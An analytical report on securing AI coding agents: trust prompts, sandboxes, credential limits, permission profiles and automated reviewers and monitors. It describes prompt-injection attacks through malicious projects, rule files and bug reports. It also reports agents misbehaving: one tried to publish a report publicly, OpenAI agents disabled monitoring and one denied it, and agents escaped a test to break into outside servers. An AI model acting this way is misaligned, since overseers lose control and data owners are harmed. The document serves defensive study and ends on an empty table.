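Companies can use centrally managed settings to stop projects from approving their own helpers, but Adversa AI seldom sees them do so, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*. Claude Code runs without a terminal on automated build servers, so the trust dialog never appears. A stranger's proposed code change could start a helper there and expose the server's credentials without anyone's consent.

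Attackers already exploit folder trust. *Before the first prompt* (2026), from Datadog Security Labs, cites a campaign described by Microsoft in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, and the VS Code editor then ran a task in the project. A worm called Miasma planted agent settings in a Microsoft Azure repository so that its code ran when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response, The Hacker News reports. A developer who opened the Azure project would have had good reason to answer that they trusted its source.

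### The built-in browsers

Makers have also cited folder trust in response to reports about features with little obvious connection to it. In October 2026, Forever Security reported that the built-in browsers in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop let a local web page in a malicious project read files across the whole disk once the developer clicked a link to it. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports and cited Workspace Trust, VS Code's name for folder trust.

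Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security that developers can't use a project in one of these tools unless they trust it, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'", and that in practice the prompt gives the user "zero protection". Weizman's claim is based on experience rather than measurement, but it challenges the makers' position more directly than the complaint about wording does, because even a perfectly worded prompt does little if developers have to accept it to use the project.

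Anthropic's own judgement seems to have varied. It declined the report that Forever Security filed on July 23 but accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later. As of October 29, 2026, Codex and VS Code had no fix, and OpenAI had not replied to Forever Security since its report of July 27. Help Net Security lists only those two flaws as unfixed, which implies that Anthropic has fixed the one in Claude Desktop. The flaws in Cursor and GitHub Copilot were different because an ordinary web page could trigger them. Both makers released fixes in October.

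### When consent transfers responsibility

The makers' defence in all three disputes is that the developer agreed. Whether that defence holds depends on the older idea of informed consent, under which a person who agrees to a risk takes on responsibility for it only if they were told what would happen and could practically have refused. Someone who approves an edit to one file has not agreed to an edit of another. And if refusing means giving up the tool, agreeing is weak evidence that the person judged the risk acceptable.

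In the GhostApproval cases, the approval prompts in Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity were inaccurate. Developers could easily have refused, since declining a single edit has little downside, but the prompts gave them no reason to. Amazon Q and Windsurf gave developers a choice only after the damage was done, and Augment gave them none.

In TrustFall, the Claude Code and Copilot dialogs also fail on accuracy, because a reasonable person would not read "trust this folder" as permission to start programs that can read the whole account. Gemini's dialog comes closest to passing, but the attacker chooses the helper's name, and a malicious program called "linter" looks like a routine code checker. The browser flaws arguably fail both tests, because few people who trust a folder expect that a page inside it can read the rest of the disk and, if Weizman is right, few could have refused and kept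 working.

A serious argument in the makers' defense is that a developer who trusts a project will normally install its packages or run its tests, and that code runs under the same account with the same access. An attacker hardly needs a symbolic link or a helper program if the developer is about to run the project's code anyway. The makers can also argue that no toolmaker can protect people who knowingly run hostile code.

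This reply works for developers who had already decided to run the project, but not for those who open it to find out whether it is safe to run. Developers have long inspected unfamiliar code before running it, and a coding agent is a natural tool for this. But the trust dialog comes first, so by the time the agent can inspect the code, some of it may already have run.

The trust question is also probably too hard for anyone to answer well. Willison (2025), writing about an Anthropic agent that operates a web browser, thought it unreasonable to expect end users to make good decisions about such risks. Developers know more than most browser users, but Datadog Security Labs calls the decision a "hard (impossible) call" even for them, because an attack can succeed if the reviewer misses a single hiding place. Datadog sells a product that monitors coding agents, so it benefits from this conclusion,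 but its tests support it. In August 2026 it got trusted projects to run code before the user's first request in both Codex and Claude Code, without using the hooks that a careful reviewer would check first.

Even fully informed consent covers only the person who gives it. The settings-file leak exposed the owner's password for a medical records database, and no one asked the patients in that database for their consent. A developer can accept a risk to a personal laptop, but has a much weaker claim to accept one on behalf of an employer or its customers.

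### What better prompts could repair

The accuracy failures are the easiest to fix. Wiz recommends that tools find a link's real destination before showing the prompt, warn clearly when that destination is outside the project, and write nothing until the user approves. Google, Amazon and Cursor each shipped a fix in about three months.

Adversa AI proposes that projects should no longer be able to approve their own helper programs, and that each new helper should need separate approval in a dialog that defaults to "no". This would interrupt teams that share helpers through their project files, although Adversa AI would let a developer opt in once through personal settings.

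Making refusal practical takes more work, because the tool has to remain useful in a project that the developer does not trust. Claude Code's old option to trust a folder without its helpers partly achieved this. Codex goes further by not loading hooks from untrusted projects, and even in trusted ones the user must review each hook's exact definition before it runs, according to Datadog Security Labs. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an August 2026 release that also blocks the use of credentials in untrusted repositories. If an agent can read and explain a project without loading its settings, the developer can refuse to trust the project and still use the agent.

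Better prompts still leave gaps. Codex's review covers a hook's definition but not the scripts that the hook calls. Anthropic warns that a project's MCP file does not list every helper a session can load, since plugins and account settings can add others. A developer who clicks through a short question may well also click through a detailed list. Datadog Security Labs therefore advises developers to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials, where a wrong answer to the prompt does little harm.

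## The view that an agent should reach only what its task needs

Datadog Security Labs' advice to use a disposable environment assumes that developers will sometimes answer a prompt wrongly. Supporters of least privilege share that assumption and try to make the answer matter less. If an agent cannot open a file, nobody has to judge whether a request to open it is safe. Someone sets the limits before the work starts, and the operating system or an outside service enforces them whatever the model does.

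### Lack of access as the default

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing systems that protect stored information. One of them, least privilege, limits the damage from an accident. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege.

A second principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to deny access by default. Designers should list what the system allows rather than what it forbids. A legitimate user who is mistakenly refused access soon complains, but nobody may notice a missing prohibition, since ordinary users rarely try what it should have blocked. Claude Code's sandbox restricts reading with a list of what is forbidden, so a developer who forgets to list a credential folder sees no error message.

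Saltzer and Schroeder also define "confinement" as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring the program cannot release it. This is close to what a developer wants from a coding agent. In 1975, systems that could control information after releasing it to a program were rare and incomplete.

Least privilege is still uncommon in practice. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

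### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some permissions are fairly harmless alone but dangerous together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three permissions prevents this kind of theft.

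Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", prefers limiting an agent's access to detecting attacks, because models cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's. Some vendors claim their products catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security, since an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the vulnerabilities Willison had collected, usually by blocking the route by which data could be sent out. But they cannot do this for users who combine tools from different makers, as MCP encourages them to. In the 2025 theft from private GitHub repositories, a single MCP server supplied all three ingredients of the attack: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

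In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 studies and found that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. They list enforceable limits on an agent's authority among eleven open research challenges.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

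- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers attacks that make an agent delete or alter something.

Coding agents fit the rule poorly. Fixing a test in a private project involves reading private code, running commands and often reading documentation or bug reports that strangers wrote. The internal coding agent in Meta's example can access sensitive systems and change them, but does not take untrusted input. A filter checks who wrote each piece of data before it enters the agent's context, and people review material that the filter wrongly blocks. This might work in a large company that writes most of its own code, but it would be much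 harder for a developer whose project depends on hundreds of outside packages.

An agent's combination of permissions can also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then lose its outgoing connection before opening internal systems.

Meta's rule does little about accidents, such as the password leak NordLayer found, which involved no attacker. Meta says the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

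### Limits on the developer's machine

The most direct limit is on which folders an agent's commands can read. In Claude Code's sandbox, a developer can block the whole home folder and then reopen the current project, because the narrower rule applies where two overlap. These rules are easy to get wrong. In Anthropic's example, a single dot stands for the project folder, but in the developer's personal settings file the same dot refers to Claude Code's own settings folder, so the project stays blocked. A separate setting blocks the home folder and other places that hold a user's files without the need for path rules.

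The sandbox also stops commands from changing Claude Code's settings files, which a hijacked agent could otherwise edit to give itself more access. This partly addresses the weakness Ganesan found in safeguards that run inside the agent they are meant to restrain.

A network allowlist limits where commands can send data. A sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each destination. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file limits and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out SSH keys. Without file limits, it could alter the system, escape the sandbox and regain network access.

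Allowlists can also be too coarse. An entry for github.com covers the company's repositories and everyone else's, including an attacker's. By default, the proxy does not inspect encrypted traffic, and a program may be able to misstate its destination. Anthropic wrote in a 2025 post that a compromised Claude Code could not steal a user's SSH keys. In its current documentation, it is more cautious, writing that sandboxing reduces risk but "is not a complete isolation boundary".

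A developer can run the whole agent inside a container, which is a closed-off environment with its own files, or on a separate virtual machine. This also isolates the tools and helper programs that Claude Code's built-in sandbox leaves out. The agent can open only what the developer has copied into that environment or connected to it. But the agent still needs credentials to push code or use a cloud service, and those credentials give it access to systems outside the environment.

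### Limits on what a credential can do elsewhere

A service such as GitHub checks the credential sent with a request and allows whatever that credential permits. It has no information about the sandbox on a developer's laptop, so a sandbox that lets the agent contact GitHub does not reduce what the credential permits. According to Parkinson and colleagues, one common type of GitHub token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires two read-only tools in that repository.

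OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore recommends limits in both places. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The agent is allowed to read the code, run approved tests and propose a change, but not to merge it. If text in the project leads the agent to disable a security test, the repository's own rules should block the change before it reaches production. The agent could still waste time or propose something harmful.

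Credential masking lets an agent's commands use a service without holding the real secret. Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder that lasts for one session. When the command sends a request to an approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret. If the placeholder ends up in a transcript or a saved permission rule, a thief can't use it.

Anthropic describes several conditions that a developer could easily miss. The proxy has to decrypt requests to make the replacement, which requires an experimental setting. On macOS, Claude Code can mask environment variables but not files, so it blocks the files instead. If the developer names no hosts, the proxy sends the real value to any host on the allowlist. If the pattern for finding a secret inside a file matches nothing, sandboxed commands can by default read the real file.

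Masking stops an agent from copying a secret, but a hijacked agent can still send harmful requests through the proxy. The web version of Claude Code partly addresses this for Git with a proxy that holds the real GitHub token and checks what the agent is trying to do, such as whether it is pushing only to the configured branch. Ganesan also objects that anyone who obtains a secret kept behind a vault or proxy can still use it.

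Short-lived credentials reduce what a thief could gain. In OpenAI's account, a new task receives a token tied to the agent and the person who started the task. The harness then exchanges this token for narrower ones, each for a specific resource and action. GitHub already offers apps tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. Expiry matters because stopping an agent does not cancel a token it already holds. OpenAI therefore treats stopping the agent and revoking its access as separate steps.

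Ganesan proposes replacing copyable secrets with hardware keys. A separate program would use the laptop's secure hardware to hold a different key for each service. The harness, not the model, would supply the service's address, so an agent tricked into contacting an attacker's server would have no key that worked there. A person would sign a mandate listing the permitted services and actions, and would separately approve risky actions such as publishing a package. The service would then issue a short-lived token that worked only with the key for that service. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation. A hijacked agent could also still misuse any service its mandate covered.

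### A profile for "fix the failing test"

Codex's permission profiles, which are still in beta, show how these limits work on a task. The profile below is for the online shop described earlier, where the developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. It combines rules from OpenAI's examples.

| Rule | What it does | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| `extends = ":workspace"` | Blocks changes outside the project and temporary folders, and changes to the project's Codex settings | Any edit to the shop's code, tests and build scripts |
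| `":root" = "deny"` | Blocks reading the rest of the disk, including SSH keys, browser data, old transcripts and other clients' code | Whatever a narrower rule reopens |
| `":minimal" = "read"` | Reopens the system folders that common tools need | The contents of those folders, which rarely include secrets |
| `"**/*.env" = "deny"`, applied to the project | Blocks reading files whose names end in .env | Passwords in source code, in environment variables or in a file called .env.production |
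| `enabled = false`, applied to the network | Blocks commands from sending data out or downloading packages | Traffic to the model, and MCP servers and connected apps, which have their own controls |

This profile would have stopped a command from collecting SSH keys or searching the home folder for other tokens. It would probably also stop the shop's test from running, because the test needs the database password in the .env file. The developer could set up a throwaway database and keep its password in a file that the pattern does not match. The profile would then need a rule allowing the database's address. If the database runs on the laptop, that rule may also allow access to other services there.

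Some risk remains after the session ends. A hijacked agent could put harmful code in a build script, which the developer might later run from an ordinary terminal with full access. For this reason, OpenAI warns users to treat changes to scripts and build steps as sensitive.

The profile can also fail to apply. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains the older sandbox setting, Codex normally follows that setting instead. A developer could write every rule correctly and still be working under the old, broader limits.

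### Testing whether a task needs a permission

Writing a profile involves guessing what a task will need. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace part of the guess with an experiment. They examine rule files, which are written project instructions for coding agents. An attacker who can edit one can use it to request access unrelated to the developer's task.

In one example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and a rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. A language model translates this instruction into three permissions: to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server. Aletheia runs the task in a sandbox with all three permissions, then runs it three more times, removing a different permission each time. A rule file that yields *n* permissions takes *n* + 1 runs. Every run uses the same instructions and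 a fresh copy of the project. If the renamed function passes its tests both with and without a permission, the task did not need that permission, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious.

Overlapping permissions complicate the test. Suppose the file also includes permission to read the whole folder that contains the archive. After the archive permission is removed, the agent can still open the archive through the folder permission, so the task will succeed whether or not the agent needs the archive. Aletheia therefore compares the operations the sandbox allows before and after the removal. If A(C) is the set of operations allowed by the full configuration and A(C⁻ᵖ) is the set allowed without permission *p*, a successful rerun counts only when A(C⁻ᵖ) is strictly smaller than A(C).

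The results for separate permissions also can't be added together. If two editing tools can each rename the function, the task succeeds if either one is removed but may fail if both are. Aletheia finds permissions that are individually unnecessary, not the smallest set that would work. A failed run also doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, since the agent may have chosen a bad plan.

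Shi and colleagues report that Aletheia flagged all 314 attack files and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones (3.5%). On the harmless files, a full check took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. These results are good, but the test was easy. Every file was tested with the same model on the same small task, renaming a function, which requires almost nothing an attacker might request. Every run also kept a baseline of ordinary permissions, such as editing the source code, which probably helped keep false flags low.

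A wider range of tasks would be harder to handle, because instructions for publishing a release are legitimate on release day but look suspicious while an agent is renaming a function. Aletheia also examines only instructions stored in the project, so it would miss any that the agent first reads on a web page.

### Permissions that expire

One session can include several tasks with different needs. A read-only token for one repository is enough to summarise its issues, but not to fix a failing build a few minutes later. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic" least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small baseline of access and borrows more when needed.

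The owner limits what the agent may access temporarily. Each grant of access expires, for example after 60 minutes for reading and 20 minutes for writing. A separate, fixed limit forbids some combinations, including all three properties in Meta's rule at once. These properties still count for the session after the access ends, because what the agent has read remains in its context.

Borrowing access also uses points from a budget that refills over time. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The system multiplies the total weight by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already accumulated. With one of Meta's three properties the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third. It also deducts more points for repeated requests. The model sees how many points each request would use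 while it plans, and it can return access early to save points.

Suppose an agent has read public bug reports and has to fix a build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 points a minute. Writing to the repository adds a way to send data out, so read and write access together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 points a minute. If the agent reads the code for 14 minutes to find the fault and then holds both permissions for six minutes, it uses 93 points. Holding both for all 20 minutes would use 240.

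In a second example, a malicious bug report contains instructions for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before it runs out of points, and it keeps access to each for 11 to 18 minutes, which is plenty of time to read them. The ceiling is what prevents the theft, because it blocks the agent from publishing anything while private data is in the session. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend that any access whose misuse cannot be undone should either fall under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

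All these figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen for illustration, so they do not show that the system works. Nobody knows yet whether models would respond sensibly to the prices. Agents do seem to need some encouragement to choose less powerful tools, since Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. The guarantees also require that the agent can act only through the system that issues access. Most working laptops hold several forgotten keys, and any one of them would break that condition.

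### What confinement costs

Coding agents are useful partly because they can explore code on their own. A test may fail because of a change in a shared library or another team's repository, and an agent that cannot read that code may fix the symptom and miss the cause. The developer often cannot list the relevant files in advance, because identifying them is most of the work of finding the fault.

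Narrow limits also break common tools. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide for the Claude Code sandbox lists many examples. Docker, which developers use to run containers, does not work in the sandbox. Most database drivers cannot connect even to an approved host, because they ignore the proxy. On macOS, Git cannot reach a server over SSH, and the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail. The guide does not report how often developers run into these problems.

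For several of them, Anthropic suggests running the command outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. This can remove more protection than the developer expects. If the command runs a script from the project, Claude can edit the script and then run it without any sandbox limits. By default, Claude may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In Manual mode the developer has to approve this, but in auto mode another model decides.

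Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, ran 12 harmless workflows that began with a reported issue. A simple lock on sessions containing untrusted material rejected ten of them. Their own system, which tracks how trustworthy and how sensitive each piece of data is, rejected none and stopped all 12 attack sequences. This is weak evidence for their system, because the sample is small and four of the seven authors work for the company Evercursion. It is better evidence that a crude version of the Rule of Two would block a lot of normal work, since developers routinely read bug reports.

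People who find a control too annoying will look for a way around it. OpenAI warns companies that obstructive controls can push employees toward tools with less oversight. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same problem in 1975 and made ease of use one of their eight principles so that people would apply protection routinely and correctly.

Sandboxing can also save developers time, because the harness does not need to ask permission to run a command that cannot reach outside the sandbox. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but the company makes the product and did not explain how it measured the reduction. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it means stricter limits do not always bring more interruptions.

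### Better defaults and limits set by an employer

Defaults matter because many developers will never write a permission profile. A tool could block well-known credential folders by default and let the developer reopen them. This would sometimes interfere with legitimate work, since Git may need to read a key file to connect over SSH. But the developer would see the error and could decide whether to allow access. If the default left the key exposed, no error would alert the developer.

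The makers also differ on what should happen when protection fails. If a missing component prevents Claude Code's sandbox from starting, the program by default runs commands without the sandbox, though a setting makes it exit instead. OpenAI says Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system cannot enforce the chosen profile. Codex's approach is more frustrating when something goes wrong, but it follows the 1975 principle that a mistake should lead to refusal.

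An employer can take some of these choices away from the developer. In Codex, an administrator can list the permitted profiles, which blocks all others, including any that OpenAI adds later. In Claude Code, an administrator can require the sandbox, stop the agent from retrying commands outside it, and restrict network access to approved hosts. These measures address the problem of consent by letting the employer, which owns the code and answers to its customers, decide how much risk to accept.

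The controls that Claude Code gives employers still leave gaps. Developers can add to some lists unless the administrator locks the relevant settings, and Anthropic provides no lock for the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. The sandbox does not work on native Windows, so a company that requires it has to move those developers to a Linux environment or a container. Developers can also run commands themselves with their usual access.

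Administrators also know less than developers about what a task needs. If they make the list too narrow, developers must wait for exceptions, and some will paste the code into another tool instead. OpenAI suggests telling people which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. Freelancers and hobbyists usually have no administrator to ask, so their protection depends on the maker's defaults and whatever they set up themselves.

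## The view that automated reviewers should watch the agent

A permission profile can allow or forbid a coding agent to push code to GitHub, but it can't distinguish a push the developer wanted from one that overwrites a colleague's work, because both use the same program, credential and destination. Supporters of automated review want a second model to make that distinction. This automated reviewer is one kind of monitor, which is any tool that watches or records what agents do.

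### The case for a second model

Fixed limits apply to whole categories of action, such as writing to a folder or contacting a server, and each category includes both wanted and unwanted actions. Apollo Research's *Hand more work to AI agents, securely* makes this argument for Watcher, a monitor the company sells. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, while Watcher checks whether the agent's actions within those limits match what the person asked for.

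The person who made the request could judge this best, but would have to read every permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Users approve 97% of the prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic concludes that many people approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, as Anthropic concedes, and people often reject a plan because they want a different design.

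*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frequent approval prompts also drive some users to switch Codex to Full Access mode, which enforces no limits. OpenAI's alternative, Auto-review, keeps the sandbox and sends only the actions that would cross its boundary to a separate reviewing agent. In an illustrative sample from inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review examined the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

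A developer approving actions by hand would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. The sample shows why long unattended sessions are impractical without some kind of reviewer, but not whether Auto-review refused the right seven actions. Anthropic says its own reviewer caught more dangerous commands than paid testers did, and that the testers got worse as their sessions went on.

### Models as insiders

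In company security, an insider is someone who already has legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in an essay on October 10, 2026 that companies should treat AI models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, according to Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*.

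NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists Nadella's seven principles, several of which support automated review. When a model recommends a high-impact action, a separate model or an independent mechanism should help verify it. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read but can't easily alter. An authorised person should be able to stop a model mid-task. Nadella also wants companies to decide independently what a model can access, so his principles support least privilege as much as automated review.

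Locks alone are not enough when the work requires access. A payroll clerk needs to see salaries, so instead of locking the clerk out, a company keeps records and requires a second signature on large payments. A coding agent similarly can't repair code it can't read. But fear of dismissal or prosecution helps keep a clerk honest, and an agent has no job to lose. A second signature is also useful partly because it comes from a different person, while a reviewer may be the same model as the agent or a closely related one.

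Nadella wrote that companies need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The reviewers built into Claude Code and Codex fit that principle poorly, because in each case one company supplies the agent, the reviewer and most of the reviewer's rules. Microsoft has its own interest in promoting this separation. Mijares Torres (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*, notes that Microsoft supplies AI models and infrastructure to corporate customers, who would need somewhere to build these controls.

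### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode sends only some actions to its reviewer. Tools that cannot change anything, including those that read files and search text, run without review. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, because the developer can check them later in the version history. In the online shop described earlier, the agent could read the failing test, find the broken function and rewrite it before the reviewer received anything.

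Permission rules that the user has saved also still apply, except for very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program. Many users have saved such rules, but auto mode ignores them because they would let the riskiest commands skip the reviewer. Anthropic admits that its list of these broad rules will always be incomplete.

The remaining actions, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, go through two stages:

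1. A fast filter answers only yes or no to the question of whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking, and if it answers no, the action runs.
2. If the filter answers yes, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.

The first stage, a filter, raises many false alarms, which the second stage is meant to clear. Reasoning carefully about every command would cost more and slow the agent down, so Anthropic does this only for the few that the filter flags. The second stage also lets through a few dangerous actions that the filter alone would have stopped.

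In both stages, the reviewer follows the same written instructions and must judge a command by what it would do, however harmless it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the reviewer must assess the script's contents. The instructions also define permission narrowly. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order, and a request to clean up old branches does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

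Anthropic supplies more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security and bypassing review, along with a short list of exceptions, such as installing packages the project already declares. By default the reviewer trusts only the repository the agent is working in. Users can add their company's servers and storage to the trusted list, and can change the rules.

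### What the reviewer does not read

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations because an agent that has justified a bad decision to itself could give the reviewer the same argument, such as that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier.

Auto mode also withholds the results of tool calls from the reviewer, because hostile text usually arrives in a file or a web page. Anthropic's example is a file that tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The reviewer doesn't need to see the file to catch this, because the user did not ask to send the passwords anywhere. A separate program on Anthropic's side scans tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

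Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives. When the reviewer also received the agent's explanations and the tool results, it did worse at catching overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, though, if an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

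Anthropic has since given the reviewer a little more context. The reviewer now receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, so it can take into account what the developer would lose.

### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route rather than work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to another attempt instead of ending the session. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a screen, as on an automated build server, it stops.

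Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user approves it in the conversation. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Administrators can add other actions that the reviewer must never approve, which lets an employer overrule a developer's consent.

### Reads pass, so the reviewer has to catch the sending

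Auto mode lets file reads run without review, so it does little to stop an agent from learning a secret. It mainly protects the secret later, when the agent tries to send it somewhere. Supervising reads more closely would be impractical because an agent may open dozens of files to fix one line, and most reads are harmless.

One of Anthropic's internal cases shows how this is supposed to work. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the second attempt, and Claude asked the user what to do next. A check on what Claude read would have found nothing wrong, because Claude had good reason to have the report and only the new destination made the action dangerous.

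The reviewer therefore needs a good deal of information about the places an agent might send data. In August 2026 Anthropic described new rules that distinguish secrets from other confidential information and set out where each may go. Auto mode now also checks whether a push would go to a public, private or trusted repository.

The reviewer does check some reading, including shell commands that search the disk for access tokens, which a default rule blocks. That rule would cover the agent in Anthropic's log that went looking for other tokens after an authentication error. It is less clear whether the reviewer checks reads of files outside the project, because Anthropic lists file reads among the actions that skip review but also says that file operations outside the project are reviewed.

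By the time a reviewer blocks the agent from sending a password, the agent has already read it, and there are copies in the transcript and with the vendor. The block keeps the password from reaching a third party, which would be the worst outcome, but a careful developer might still want to replace it.

### Watcher's live and later reviews

Apollo Research's *Watcher* describes a system that lets an employer supervise agents from several makers under one policy. Watcher attaches to the harness, intercepts each tool call and applies a series of checks that become slower and more thorough. About 60 built-in rules allow or refuse familiar commands immediately. A small, fast model scores the remaining calls, and a larger model reviews those the small one could not confidently approve. The larger model also receives more of the transcript and the developer's recent decisions in the session. Depending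 on the score, Watcher allows the action, refuses it or asks the developer.

By default, Watcher also approves file reads and text searches automatically. Auto-review works similarly, because actions inside the Codex sandbox never reach the reviewer, and the sandbox leaves most of the disk readable. Three products therefore depend on catching the agent when it acts on what it has read.

Watcher partly makes up for this with a second kind of review. While the agent works, background monitors periodically read part of the session and score it from 1 to 10 on nine kinds of harm, including exposed credentials and data sent to the wrong place. They can connect steps that look harmless on their own, such as opening a file of passwords and, much later, posting a bug report. The score depends on the likely damage, so the same action can score lower with fake data in a disposable environment than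 with real credentials. If the score is high enough, Watcher can insert a suggestion into the agent's context. Apollo says agents generally follow these suggestions, though less reliably once they have committed to a wrong approach.

This background review can use more capable models because nobody is waiting for an answer. But it can only report a leak after it has happened.

Apollo exaggerates the difference between Watcher and built-in reviewers by calling the built-in ones "developer-controlled". Anthropic lets administrators make auto mode the default for the whole organisation, switch it off or add rules that developers cannot override. Watcher's clearer advantage is that a single policy covers Claude Code, Codex and Copilot's command-line version, and that the employer gets a record of each session.

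### OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's agents

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local setups. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most capable models. It reviewed everything the agent had read and done, including the agent's reasoning, and looked for behaviour that departed from what the user or OpenAI wanted.

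The March system reviewed sessions after the fact. Over five months it covered tens of millions of sessions and produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Many came from staff testing the system. Two OpenAI teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents, received the cases that needed human review. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for problems such as coherent scheming.

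The 99.9% figure covered only coding traffic, so monitoring could still miss risks from other kinds of work. The next serious incident came in July 2026, when agents running an internal research model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those tests.

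OpenAI has since expanded the system, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes four layers. The first uses activation probes, small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. Internal Codex sessions skip this layer and go straight to the second, a reviewing model. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, that model checks a session at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free space. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

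If the reviewing model flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. One version looks for security incidents that need immediate action, and another looks for behaviour worth studying. For internal Codex use, a further layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation. These records matter because an agent's own account can be wrong. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents disabled safety monitoring during routine coding tasks and that one of them denied it.

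Urgent alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some pause the work automatically. That is quick enough for an investigation, but in Adversa AI's attack on Copilot, a stolen password reached the testers in under half a minute. This kind of monitoring can help a company identify which credentials to replace and can stop an agent that continues to misbehave, but preventing the first leak also requires a sandbox or a live reviewer.

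Monitoring may also teach a model to hide misconduct if the model earns less reward in training whenever its reasoning reveals it. When a monitor flags a training session, OpenAI therefore sends the findings to investigators but leaves the model's reward unchanged, so the findings don't directly train the model to hide misconduct.

The three systems differ in who controls them as well as in what they read:

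| | Claude Code's auto mode | Watcher | OpenAI's internal monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
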